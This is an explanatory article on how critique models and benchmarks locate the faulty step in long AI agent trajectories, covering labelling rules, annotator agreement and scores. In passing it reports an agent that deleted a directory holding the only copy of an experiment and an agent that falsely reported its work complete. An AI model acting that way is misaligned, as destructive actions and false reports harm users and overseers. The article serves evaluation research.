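# Locating errors in long agent trajectories with critique models

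## Agent trajectories and the task of finding the faulty step

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by acting, usually through software tools. It runs a command, reads the output and decides what to do next. The full ordered record of one run is called a trajectory, and each numbered entry in it is a step. When an agent fails, its developers need to know at which step the work went wrong. Researchers call finding this step error localization. Trajectories have become too long for people to check in full, so researchers have begun to give the task to critique models, or critics, which are language models that read another model's work and report the errors in it.

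### What a trajectory contains

A common format for agent runs comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompts a language model to mix reasoning with action. The record consists of thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is text the model writes for its own use, such as a plan or a note of what is still missing. An action is something the model sends to the environment, such as a search query, a shell command or a file edit. An observation is what the environment sends back.

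A thought changes nothing outside the agent and brings back no observation. It only adds to the context, the accumulated text from which the model produces its next move. In the notation of Yao and colleagues, an agent with context c(t) that writes a thought â(t) continues with the context c(t+1) = (c(t), â(t)). A mistaken thought therefore does no harm until an action relies on it, which may happen many entries later.

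Researchers divide trajectories into steps in different ways. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) group one thought, one action and the resulting observation into a single step. They judge only the thought and the action, because the environment produces the observation. In *LongRCA Bench*, a collection of 1,140 failed runs with human labels, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat each event in the original log as a step. Each entry has a number, the name and role of its sender, and its content. An agent that issues five tool calls in one output can therefore take up five steps, plus more for the tools' confirmations, so step counts from the two collections are not directly comparable.

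On either count, runs have grown. For their question-answering and fact-checking tasks, Yao and colleagues set limits of seven and five steps, because further steps brought no improvement, and they read and labelled a hundred of their question-answering runs by hand. They could reasonably advertise the format as one that humans can easily inspect. The runs that Rahman and colleagues collected average 28 steps on software repair and 33 on terminal tasks, and the longest reach 200. In LongRCA Bench the mean is 156 recorded steps and the longest run has 728. The five sources of that collection differ a good deal:

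| Source | Kind of task | Failed runs | Mean steps | Mean characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Repairing code repositories | 128 | 287.0 | 450,200 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 42 | 272.1 | 297,200 |
| TravelPlanner | Planning trips | 685 | 165.9 | 163,300 |
| WebArena Verified | Using websites | 177 | 58.8 | 131,200 |
| VitaBench | Service tasks with tools | 108 | 54.6 | 23,200 |

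At six characters per word, 450,000 characters is about 75,000 words, roughly the length of a novel, although much of it is code and tool output. The website runs have only slightly more steps than the VitaBench runs but more than five times as many characters, so the number of steps is a poor guide to the amount of text. Trajectories are longer still in the heaviest setting of *UltraHorizon*, a benchmark of exploration tasks, where they average over 400 tool calls and over 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

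Master's and doctoral students in computer science supplied the correct answers for LongRCA Bench, typically spending 30 to 40 minutes on each run. The average record is about 182,000 characters long and would take two hours to read at an ordinary speed. The students had machine-written summaries to help them find relevant entries, but had to support each label with evidence from the original record. They therefore probably searched the records more than they read them.

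### From critics of answers to critics of runs

Trained critique models predate long agent runs, and the early ones reviewed much shorter texts. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned language models to write plain-language critiques, mainly of summaries no longer than a paragraph. Human labelers found about 50% more flaws with the critic's help. The researchers worried that if people cannot check a model's output carefully, training may teach the model to give answers that look good to them but are systematically flawed.

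In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, to review code. Given a question and an answer, it returned comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the answer. To create training data with known bugs, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and explain each one as if they had caught it in review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, though the model also reported more nonexistent bugs.

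Attaching a comment to a quotation already localizes an error, and the result is easy to check when the whole answer fits on a screen or two. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that their snippets were short, that their critic could not navigate a repository of many files, and that this setting did not represent the agents expected in future. They also had not studied bugs spread over many lines, which may be hard to localize at all.

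Work on whole agent runs followed in 2025. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) published 148 annotated records of agents doing web research and repairing code, and argued that reading such records manually does not scale. Their annotators marked 841 errors, an average of about 5.7 per record. So a failed run seldom has only one error, and a critic that finds an error may not have found the one that matters.

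In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents. Each log is labeled with the responsible agent and the step where it made its decisive error. Three experts spent a total of 84.3 hours on the labels, or nearly half an hour per log. To tell whether an agent had missed a fact on a website or the fact was never there, an annotator had to visit the site. The team also left out most of the runs available from one of its systems on a popular question set, because the long logs were too complex to annotate. The median log in Who&When has 10 steps, and early evidence on error localization comes from short logs like these partly because people could label them.

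### What a critic receives and what it returns

In LongRCA Bench, the critic gets an identifier and the history of a run that has already failed, including the task instruction and any feedback that a checker gave during the run. It does not get the annotators' answer or their reasons. Because the history extends to the end of the run, the critic can judge a step wrong using evidence that appeared a hundred steps later, which a monitor watching a run in progress cannot do.

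The critic must return the responsible role and the step number. Zhang and colleagues score them separately, and a program cannot simply infer the role from the step number. In one coding run, the log lists the faulty entry, step 133, under the terminal's name. The terminal was only relaying another agent's report that its work was complete, although a required configuration file was missing. The annotators assigned responsibility to the agent that made the report.

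The only correct answer is the number of the step containing the earliest error that contributes to the failure and is never corrected. Other benchmarks define the target differently, and some require a different kind of answer. Deshpande and colleagues ask for every error in the record, each with its location, its category, the text that proves it and a short description. In one of their labeled errors, an agent writes in its thought that it will call a search agent with a detailed task, but the code that follows only prints the task. The thought and the code each look sensible alone, so a reader can find the error only by comparing them.

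Critics also receive different amounts of information. In half of their experiments, Zhang, Yin and colleagues gave the critic the correct answer to the task the agents had failed, which a developer with a test set would have. In the other half, the critic had only the log and the question.

### A lodging price that survived every check

In one travel-planning run from LongRCA Bench, a user asks for a three-day trip for one person from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale on a $1,200 budget. A team of agents shares the work, including a lodging agent, a planner, a verifier and a manager. Finding the faulty step means searching a record of 223 steps.

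At step 72, a search returns prices for several places to stay. The lodging agent then makes five calls in a single output, steps 73 to 77, each adding a candidate to a shared board. It records a flat called Clean 1br at "$483 for 2 nights" in step 73 and another, Lefferts Garden, at "$317 for 2 nights" in step 74. In the remaining calls, it also records the listed price as the total for two nights. But the task comes from the TravelPlanner benchmark, where listed prices are per night.

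Later steps then reuse the wrong figure. At step 83 the lodging agent recommends Lefferts Garden and calculates that $172 of the budget remains. At step 86 the planner assigns that money to food and activities. The verifier approves the budget, and when the transport plan changes it rechecks the lodging and keeps the two-night reading. Towards the end the manager corrects an arithmetic error in the allowance for food and activities, changing it from $357 to $257, but leaves the $317 unchanged. The final itinerary, at step 220, puts the traveller in Lefferts Garden for both nights and gives no lodging price.

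With the right unit, the plan goes over budget. The flights cost $341 and $255, or $596 together, and two nights at $317 cost $634. The total is $1,230, not including food or local transport.

The end of the trajectory omits the figure a critic needs, so the critic has to go back through the record to find the price of the chosen property. It then has to question an interpretation of that price that the lodging agent, the planner and the verifier all accepted. The search result gives prices without a unit, so the critic must bring in TravelPlanner's pricing rule from elsewhere, or at least notice that "for 2 nights" appears in the agent's notes but not in the search result they are based on. Once it has found the error, it must trace the $317 back past the places that only reuse it (the verifier's approvals, the allocation at step 86 and the recommendation at step 83). It must ignore the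 $357, which was a real error but was repaired, and stop before reaching step 72, where the search tool returned its data without error.

The faulty step could still be either 73 or 74. The property that caused the budget overrun enters the notes at step 74. The annotators chose step 73 because the misreading first appears there in the output, although that entry concerns a flat that nobody booked. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the log does not establish that step 74 depends on step 73, and correcting step 73 alone would leave the $317 entry unchanged. A critic that correctly traced the overspending would answer 74 and be marked wrong under exact scoring. The common tolerance of five steps either way would accept that answer, but it would also accept 72 or 77 from a critic with worse reasons.

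The example is also limited because the benchmark's own evaluator failed this run on commonsense checks and never ran the budget test. The budget calculation is part of the later diagnosis. The case is therefore good evidence of how an early misreading can persist through several checks and a nearby correction, but weaker evidence that step 73 caused the official verdict.

### Whether a run failed, where and why

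Whether a run failed is usually decided by a test at the end, such as whether the code passes. This result can hide serious mistakes made earlier in the run. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Agents can also make a mistake and then recover. In the same study, they solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they had made a mistake. A critic can therefore correctly find an error in a run that succeeded, and a correct verdict of failure does not locate the error. Some failed runs even end on a step that annotators labelled correct, which Rahman and colleagues call silent failures.

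Error localization gives the number of the step where a run went wrong, but it doesn't explain the error. In this run, the lodging agent treated a nightly price as the total for two nights. A developer needs that explanation to know what to change, perhaps the search tool's output, which could state the unit. The annotators of LongRCA Bench wrote down their reasons for every label, but only the role and the step count towards a critic's score. A critic could get full marks for naming step 73 even if its reason was that the flat was too expensive.

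Early work on single answers already showed a gap between noticing that something is wrong and explaining what is wrong. Saunders and colleagues trained the same models to judge whether an answer had a flaw and to write a critique naming it. They found no clear trend of critiques catching up with judgements as models grew larger, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into words.

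Explanations are also harder to grade. Rahman and colleagues had two language models classify mistakes that human annotators had already located, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two models reached 0.66 for the broad family of a mistake, such as reasoning or planning, and 0.64 for whether it was a new error or the consequence of an earlier one, but only 0.30 for its specific type.

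## What counts as the error, and how well people agree on it

To mark a critic's answer right or wrong, someone must first decide which step counts as the error. The benchmarks use different rules for this, which can lead to different steps in the same run. Even under one rule, people who read the same record often disagree.

### Rival definitions of the faulty step

The simplest target is the first mistake. Rahman and colleagues use it in Traverse, their benchmark of human-labeled agent runs. They count a step as an error when it meets three conditions. It must be a decision that changes something, so merely reading a file cannot be an error. It must be wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. And it must take the run off any path that could still solve the task. The first mistake, m, is the earliest such step, with m = ⊥ if every step is correct.

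The third condition must mean that the step leads the agent off the path to a solution, even if the agent can later return. Taken literally, it rules out recovery, because an agent that has left every path to a solution cannot succeed. But Rahman and colleagues say that a later step can offset an error, and agents solved the task in 343 of their 2,518 runs despite a labelled mistake. Their prompt for critics uses a different definition, in which an error must contribute directly to a wrong outcome or prevent a correct one. A critic following this prompt would skip a mistake that the agent soon repaired, while an annotator applying the three conditions would mark it.

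In Who&When, Zhang, Yin and colleagues look for the mistake whose correction would have made a failed run succeed. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ(i,t) be the run that results from replacing a mistake by agent i at step t with a correct action and leaving everything before it unchanged. The mistake is a decisive error if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0. If a run has several decisive errors, they choose the earliest.

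The definition of a decisive error corrects one step and also adjusts the later actions "accordingly to ensure correctness". If every later action becomes correct, fixing almost any mistake makes the run succeed, even a mistake the agent had already repaired. The earliest decisive error is then usually the first mistake. On a narrower reading, later steps change only where they depended on the corrected one. Mistakes the agent repaired then no longer count, but a run with two independent fatal errors has no decisive error, because fixing either one leaves the other. The experts labelled the logs by reading them, without rerunning the agents. When several agents had made mistakes, the experts chose the most severe one, and Zhang, Yin and colleagues concede that severity can be subjective.

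Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) adopt the same test in *TRAJDEBUG* for TrajErrBench, their set of 486 failed runs. But their annotators set aside mistakes that the agent later repaired, which fits only the narrower reading. The choice of reading matters because most runs contain many errors. In a separate sample of 50 failed runs, their annotators labeled every local error and counted 381, or 7.62 per run. Of the 331 that were not the critical error, agents later repaired 62%, and another 7% remained but had no effect. The other 31%, about two per run, persisted to the final outcome. So the first mistake will often not be the decisive one, and other errors usually remain alongside the decisive one at the end of the run.

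For LongRCA Bench, Zhang, Feng and colleagues define the answer as the earliest contributing error that nobody corrected. In teams of agents, if a handoff instruction already contains the error and the recipient follows it, the answer is the handoff. The recipient's step is the answer only if the recipient departs from the instruction or adds an error of its own. A verifier's failure to catch an earlier error does not count as the answer.

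Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, reach the opposite verdict on verifiers. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, targets the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

t* = min { t : Ω(T≤t ⊕ T′) = 0 for every T′ in C(T≤t) }

Here T≤t is the run up to step t, C(T≤t) is the set of ways the system could continue from there, and ⊕ joins the two parts. Ω is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the formula gives the first step after which every continuation fails. Chen and colleagues also take each agent's duties into account when they apply it. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later is supposed to catch invented facts, the run remains recoverable until the verifier misses it, so they assign the failure to the verifier's step. Without considering duties, the formula would often give an even later step, because another agent might still notice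 the error.

All these rules identify a single step as the error. Zhang, Feng and colleagues write that MP-Bench, which In, Tanjim and colleagues introduced in 2026, instead allows for several plausible failure-inducing steps. They also list a dataset that marks three separate points in time for each failed run.

### One run, several answers

An invented run shows how far the rules can diverge. A planner, an analyst and a verifier must calculate a company's July net sales in euros and email the figure to a client.

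1. The planner lists the files in a folder, which have months in their names.
2. The planner copies the June file into the working folder.
3. The planner notices the date and replaces it with the July file.
4. The planner tells the analyst to add up the column of gross sales, although the task asks for net.
5. The analyst adds up the gross column.
6. The analyst converts the total to euros.
7. The analyst writes a short report.
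8. The verifier, whose job is to check the report against the task, approves it.
9. The planner drafts the email.
10. The planner sends it.

| Rule | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake (Traverse) | 2 | Wrong on the evidence, even though the planner repaired it |
| Decisive error (Who&When), all later steps made correct | 2 | A correct step 2 followed by correct steps succeeds |
| Decisive error (Who&When), only dependent steps change | 4 | Fixing the instruction fixes the total |
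| Earliest unrepaired root (LongRCA Bench) | 4 | The handoff already contained the error |
| Missed recovery (TraceElephant, by duties) | 8 | The verifier should have caught it |
| Every continuation fails (TraceElephant, formula alone) | 10 | Until then the planner could still have corrected the figure |

The rules' results differ further if the analyst also used an out-of-date exchange rate at step 6. Correcting step 4 or step 6 alone would then still leave a wrong figure, so the narrow test finds no decisive error, while LongRCA's rules still identify step 4.

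Or suppose the planner had correctly asked for net sales at step 4, but someone had mislabelled the columns in the file and a note about this appeared only at step 9. The instruction was right given the evidence available at step 4, so it is not an error under Traverse's conditions. LongRCA's annotators could still choose it as the root, since Zhang, Feng and colleagues say a root need not be recognizable when it occurs.

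The useful answer depends on what the developer wants to fix. Someone rewriting the planner's instructions needs step 4, while someone deciding where to put a stronger check needs step 8. A critic could do well on one benchmark and badly on another just because it learned the first benchmark's rule for which step counts as the error.

### Scoring a prediction

Most of the scores in this field come from four measures. Write m for the labelled step and m̂ for the critic's prediction.

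- **Exact step accuracy** is the share of runs in which m̂ = m.
- **Tolerance accuracy (±k)** is the share in which |m̂ − m| ≤ k. Rahman and colleagues use k = 1 and k = 3, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues use k = 5.
- **Mean absolute error** is the average of |m̂ − m|, measured in steps.
- **Responsible-agent accuracy** is the share of runs in which the critic names the labelled agent or role.

A fixed tolerance accepts a much larger share of the possible answers on short runs. The median log in Who&When has 10 steps, and a tolerance of five accepts at least six of them, wherever the label falls. In the median LongRCA run, which has 145 steps, it accepts at most 11. If the label for the invented run is step 4, the same tolerance would accept every answer except step 10, including step 8, which is a different fault by a different agent.

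Mean absolute error has no upper limit, so one prediction that is off by 200 steps can outweigh dozens of exact hits. It also depends on how unusable answers are scored. LongRCA Bench counts a missing or impossible step number as wrong for both step accuracies but excludes it from the mean error. A critic that gave no answer on hard runs could therefore lower its mean error while its accuracy fell.

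Responsible-agent accuracy needs a baseline, because a run involves few agents and some of them get most of the blame. Zhang, Feng and colleagues calculated that always naming the most common responsible agent in each of their five sources would score 40.3%. In the VitaBench runs, which have only two roles, this would score 82.4%. The measure also differs between benchmarks. In TraceElephant the responsible agent is by definition the one acting at the failure step, but in LongRCA Bench it may be a different agent, as with the report that the terminal relayed.

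### How far annotators agree

Each team measured agreement before settling disputes. The table uses Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which all correct for chance agreement.

| Dataset | Mean steps | Agreement on the step | Agreement on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajErrBench, tool use | 29.3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.91 | – |
| Traverse | 28 to 33 (science 10) | Cohen's kappa 0.73 | – |
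| TrajErrBench, coding | 119.7 | Fleiss' kappa 0.67 | – |
| TraceElephant | – | Krippendorff's alpha 0.64 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.72 |
| LongRCA Bench | 156.3 | 40.3% exact | 66.1% |

The LongRCA figure is a plain percentage, but it is roughly comparable with the kappas. Kappa is (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. Two people picking steps from a record of 150 entries would seldom agree by chance, so e is small and kappa is close to p. On that basis, LongRCA's annotators reached a kappa of about 0.4, well below the others.

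Zhang, Feng and colleagues give the most detailed account of the disagreements, based on 310 pairs of annotations covering 294 runs. The median gap between two annotators was 5 steps, but 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Of the 185 pairs that chose different steps, only 31 were within five steps of each other. The median gap was 0 when two annotators blamed the same role and 42 when they blamed different roles, which happened in 101 of the 185 mismatches. When annotators disagreed, they had mostly picked different errors rather than different starting points for the same error.

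The coding runs in TrajErrBench are also long, but their annotators agreed much more often, so length alone doesn't explain the low figure. Having to assign blame among several agents probably makes the task harder. The definition may matter too, since Traverse's annotators only had to find the earliest wrong step, while LongRCA's also had to judge what caused the failure and whether anyone repaired it. No team had annotators label the same runs under two definitions, so how much each factor contributes is unknown.

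Some of the higher agreement figures may be inflated. Annotators of Traverse's 102 science runs saw suggestions from a language model on screen. They were told to verify each step independently, but seeing the same suggestions could still have made two annotators more likely to agree.

A perfect score on LongRCA Bench may not be a sensible target, because most of the final labels began as one person's choice. In the main round of annotation, 747 of the 1,041 runs had a single annotator. Two experts ruled on disagreements only where a run had several annotations, although a final check covered every run that was kept. If the final check left a single annotator's label unchanged, a second annotator would probably match it in roughly 40% of runs, about as often as any two annotators matched each other.

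Labels based on several annotations may be easier to match. Suppose two annotators work independently, each matches such a label with probability p, and they never choose the same wrong step. They then agree on p² of runs, so 40.3% agreement implies a p of about 63%. If some runs are much harder than others, the average p is lower. It falls to 40.3% in the extreme case where annotators always match the label on some runs and never match it on the rest.

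A critic scoring between 40% and 63% on LongRCA Bench would therefore do about as well as the graduate students who labelled it. Gains far beyond that range might come as much from learning the annotators' habits as from finding errors. Published critics have not yet reached even 40%, since the best method that Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested finds fewer than a quarter of the labelled roots. Taking the square root of kappa in the same way puts a single annotator at about 85% on Traverse and 82% on TrajErrBench's coding runs.

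Disputed labels affect comparisons between critics less. Zhang, Feng and colleagues drew one annotator's label at random for each of the 294 runs, rescored six methods against those labels, and repeated this 10,000 times. The same method came first on exact step accuracy in every draw. The full ranking stayed the same in 98.4% of draws on that measure, but in only 72.2% on tolerance accuracy.

All six methods scored higher against the randomly drawn labels than against the final ones, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. If settling disputes had made the labels more accurate, and the critics tended to find the true errors, we would expect higher scores against the final labels. The differences are small, but they are a reason not to assume the final labels are all correct.

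### Failures with no single turning point

Every rule for choosing one step as the error assumes that a failed run has such a step. Rahman and colleagues found none in 588 of their failed runs, about 43% of the total that failed. They call these diffuse failures and describe them as building up gradually through several weak decisions. Diffuse failures make up 50% of failed runs in software engineering, 43% in terminal work and 28% in science.

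In the data, a diffuse failure is a failed run in which annotators marked no step as wrong. Such a run may have declined gradually, but the labels alone don't show that, because the three conditions for an error can also leave every step unmarked. For example, an agent that never opens the file containing the answer may make no wrong decision that changes anything, and an agent misled by a false error message may act sensibly on the evidence it has. Annotators may also have missed some errors.

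Other datasets suggest that the definition accounts for part of the 43%. When Qi and colleagues asked three annotators which step was responsible for each failure, at least two chose the same one in 91.9% of the coding runs and 98.2% of the tool-use runs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues reviewed 1,200 failed runs, discarded only 60 for unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or inadequate evidence, and marked a root in all the others. Their runs may have had clearer turning points than Traverse's, but their annotators may also have named a step where Traverse's would have named none. That would help explain why they so often named different steps.

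A single step index is a reasonable description when an early error carries through to the end, which by Traverse's count is still the more common kind of failure. It describes a diffuse failure badly, because no single step caused it. A critic that must name a step will have to blame one anyway. If it may answer that there is no mistake, as in Traverse, it gives the failed run the same answer as a flawless one. Traverse's localization scores cover only runs with a labelled first mistake, so they don't show how a critic would behave on the other runs. A developer with a batch of failed runs can't remove the diffuse ones before using a critic, because nobody has labelled them yet.

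Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that a single index simplifies failures with several causes. The alternatives are to accept any of several steps, as MP-Bench does, or to ask for every error in the record, as Deshpande and colleagues do in TRAIL. Both describe such failures better but make scoring harder. Accepting more steps makes it easier to hit one by luck, and if a critic can list any number of errors, the scoring must penalize false alarms.

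## Benchmarks for step-level error localization and current scores

The first benchmarks for this task were Who&When and TRAIL, both published in May 2025, which together contain 332 records. Other teams have since published larger collections, one averaging more than 150 steps per run. On the longer runs, even the best models tested usually identify the wrong step.

| Benchmark | Source tasks | Runs | Mean length | Errors | Labels |
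|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | General assistant questions | 184 | 22.2 steps | Natural | Responsible agent, decisive step |
| TRAIL | Web research, code repair | 148 | – | Natural | Every error, with its category |
| AgentProcessBench | Questions, web research, tool calls, customer service | 1,000 | 8.5 agent steps | Natural | Every agent step |
| TELBench | Web research | 1,000 | 12.0 spans | Natural | Every span |
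| TrajErrBench | Tool use, coding | 486 | 29.3 (tools), 119.7 (coding) | Natural | Decisive error |
| LongRCA Bench | Code repair, command line, travel, websites, services | 1,140 | 156.3 steps | Natural | Responsible role, earliest unrepaired root |
| Traverse | Code repair, terminal work, bioinformatics | 1,423 | 31.2 steps | Natural | First mistake |
| RootSE | Repository-level coding | 102 | 51.7 steps | Natural | Earliest decisive error |
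| Who&When Pro | – | 12,326 | 7.5 steps | Injected | Agent, step, error type |

Natural errors are ones the agent made during its ordinary work. The benchmarks measure length in different units. AgentProcessBench counts only the agent's own messages, while a TELBench span can cover many entries of the raw log.

### How researchers built the collections

Who&When contains 184 logs, 126 from agent teams that an algorithm put together and 58 from teams that people designed. One answer changes a score by about half a percentage point, and because the logs are short, a critic has few steps to choose from. Who&When is useful for checking whether a critic can tell which agent in a team is at fault, but it provides little evidence about long runs. TRAIL is better for testing whether a critic finds all the errors in a log, since its annotators marked every error they found.

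*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains labels for all 8,509 agent steps in 1,000 runs. It uses 50 tasks from each of four existing test sets: HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several articles), GAIA (web research), BFCL (sequences of tool calls) and τ²-Bench (customer service conversations). Five models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, attempted every task, so readers can compare how different agents fail at the same task.

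The annotators labeled each step correct, neutral or incorrect. Neutral steps are reasonable but make no progress, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error. Once an agent made a mistake, the annotators marked every step that depended on it as incorrect until the agent fixed it or moved on to something unrelated. Under this rule, a weak agent can still have a relatively high share of correct steps. Qwen3-4B did, despite solving the fewest tasks, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks and had less time to accumulate errors.

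The annotators could also see labels proposed by three language models. To find out how much this influenced them, Fan and colleagues had a separate group label 100 of the runs without the proposals. The new labels matched the old ones on 84% of steps.

Deep-research agents answer questions through long series of searches. For *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three models under two agent frameworks on 465 research tasks, for a total of 2,790 runs. They grouped the log entries into spans, each covering one local goal such as checking a source. Two language models then proposed which spans contained errors, and seven human experts accepted, changed or added to the proposals. Each expert spent over 300 hours on this.

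In TELBench, the benchmark Wang and colleagues drew from these runs, a span is an error if the agent commits in it to a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affects its answer. Failed searches and tentative guesses don't count. The researchers found 1,890 runs with at least one error and kept 1,000 where the record contained the evidence and the boundaries of the error were clear. TELBench scores therefore measure performance on the better-defined cases. The mispriced flat in the travel-planning run would probably not have qualified, because proving that error requires a pricing rule from outside the record. Even when a critic names the right span, the developer still has to search the entries inside it.

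In TrajErrBench, Qi and colleagues applied one definition of the decisive error to both short tool-use runs and long coding runs. This makes it more suitable than most benchmarks for comparing short and long runs, though the runs differ in task as well as length.

LongRCA Bench has the longest runs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues kept only runs that the original task's evaluator had marked as failed, and removed debugging runs and infrastructure failures. Three models (MiniMax-M2.5, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-Plus) produced the runs, but only the travel-planning and VitaBench sets have runs from all three. All the software and terminal runs come from MiniMax-M2.5 in one custom team of agents, so a critic's score on them may partly reflect how well it handles that team's particular behavior.

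Travel planning also makes up 60% of the collection, so the overall score depends mostly on travel plans. A smaller version, LongRCA-Mini, corrects for this by taking 40 runs from each of the five sources, 200 in total. It is small enough to test many models on, but Zhang, Feng and colleagues recommend it only for preliminary comparisons.

For Traverse, Rahman and colleagues took software and terminal runs from published collections, including TRAIL, and produced the science runs themselves by having eight models analyse bioinformatics data. They discarded runs with missing or malformed steps and balanced faulty runs against clean ones. That left 885 runs with a labelled mistake and 538 without. The clean runs make it possible to count false alarms at the level of whole runs, which benchmarks made up only of faulty runs, such as LongRCA Bench and TELBench, don't allow.

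*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) introduced RootSE, a much smaller set of 102 human-reviewed coding runs. At that size, a critic's score has a margin of error of up to ten points either way, so RootSE can distinguish a good method from a poor one but can't distinguish between two good ones.

### What injected errors make cheap and what they may distort

Natural errors in long trajectories are slow to label. If researchers insert the errors themselves, they know where each one is without reading the trajectory. They can also choose the type of error and produce as many examples as they can run. Liu, Xi and colleagues built *Who&When Pro* (2026) this way, with 12,326 runs, more than ten times as many as LongRCA Bench. People reviewed 100 of the *Who&When Pro* runs, or 0.8%, according to the comparison by Zhang, Feng and colleagues.

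The label reliably marks where the insertion happened, but the insertion may not have caused the failure, since the agent may recover from it and then fail for another reason. The researchers can check this by rerunning the agent without the insertion, although one successful rerun is weak evidence because agents vary from run to run.

Inserted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. If an inserted step differs in style from the steps around it, a critic can detect it without understanding the task. An otherwise sound run also contains few other errors, whereas natural failures usually contain several, and much of the critic's task is to identify which one caused the failure. Finally, the designer of the insertions chooses where they fall in the run and what they look like, while in natural runs these depend on the task. Fan and colleagues found that first errors on HotpotQA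 and GAIA often came at the first step, while those on τ²-Bench tended to come later, when the agent broke a company policy or misread a new request.

These distortions could also be reversed, because someone could design injected errors that are subtler than any agents make by themselves. Injected errors are probably most useful for training critics and for controlled comparisons, such as placing the same error early or late in otherwise similar runs. The smaller collections of natural errors are better evidence of how often a critic will find the mistakes agents really make.

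### Scores for naming the right step

When Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced Who&When, their best method found the decisive step in 14.2% of the logs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues later tested five existing methods on the same logs with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and these scored between 30.4% and 36.4%. Their own method, RCTA, reached 41.8%.

TRAIL's best-known figure is also from its launch, when Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 11%. Scores on Who&When have more than doubled since then, so 11% is a poor guide to what newer models could do on TRAIL. Critics on TRAIL must also give the category of each error as well as its location, so the 11% isn't a step accuracy.

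The highest score on any of these benchmarks is 65.8% for finding the first error, which Gemini 3 Flash Preview achieved in its thinking mode on AgentProcessBench. It was the best of the 20 models and model settings that Fan and colleagues tested. Two things make high scores easier on this benchmark. The runs are short, and the score covers all 1,000 of them, so a critic also earns a point when it correctly reports that a run has no errors. On HotpotQA, where agents succeeded in 161 of 250 runs, the small LLaMA-3.2-3B scored 58.4% on first errors while labelling only 44.3% of individual steps correctly. It probably earned most of those points on runs without errors. The 65.8% is therefore not comparable with scores on Traverse or LongRCA Bench, which count only runs that contain an error.

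Every run in TELBench contains an error. Among models that read the spans without further help, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding the first error span in 15.7% of runs. A blind guess among 12 spans would be right about 8% of the time. On the 400 runs that Wang and colleagues classed as hard, the four models they tested without help scored between 1.8% and 8.5%. With an auditing procedure that tracks the agent's claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved the best overall score, 24.1%.

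Models did better at finding some of the error spans than at finding the first one. With the same procedure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 score of 54.9% for error spans in general. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are faulty, with recall, the share of faulty items that get flagged. One would expect this difference if critics notice the later consequences of an error more readily than its beginning.

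For LongRCA-Mini, Zhang, Feng and colleagues gave five models the whole log in a single prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol named the exact step in 17.0% of runs and the responsible role in 53.0%. The other models' exact-step scores ranged from 3.5% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to 11.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol's 17.0% is much better than chance, since a blind guess on runs this long would be right only one or two percent of the time, although the score looks close to the TELBench result. The highest exact-step score on LongRCA-Mini was 31.5%, from Kimi K3 using RCTA, which retrieves likely steps from the log before choosing between them.

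These figures are fairly noisy. GPT-5.6 Sol's 17.0% is 34 of 200 runs, with a margin of error of about five points either way. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 8.5% in one pass over the 200 runs and 7.5% in another. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran RCTA three times on the same 30 runs, it scored 26.7%, 30.0% and 43.3%, and any two repeats gave the same step in only 50% to 57% of runs.

In 56 of the 200 runs, all 24 attempts (four of the models, each using six methods) missed the labelled step. Some of those errors may be very hard to find. In other runs, the label may be one that most people would not have chosen, given how often the annotators disagreed.

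Rahman and colleagues tested six models on Traverse. The first two numeric columns give exact step accuracy on runs that contain a mistake, and the last two give F1 for deciding whether a run contains a mistake.

| Critic | Exact step, software | Exact step, terminal | Detection F1, software | Detection F1, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 65.1% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 69.9% | 87.2% |
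| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 65.0% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 64.9% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 63.7% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 42.8% | 88.2% |
| Calling every run faulty | – | – | 67.5% | 85.7% |

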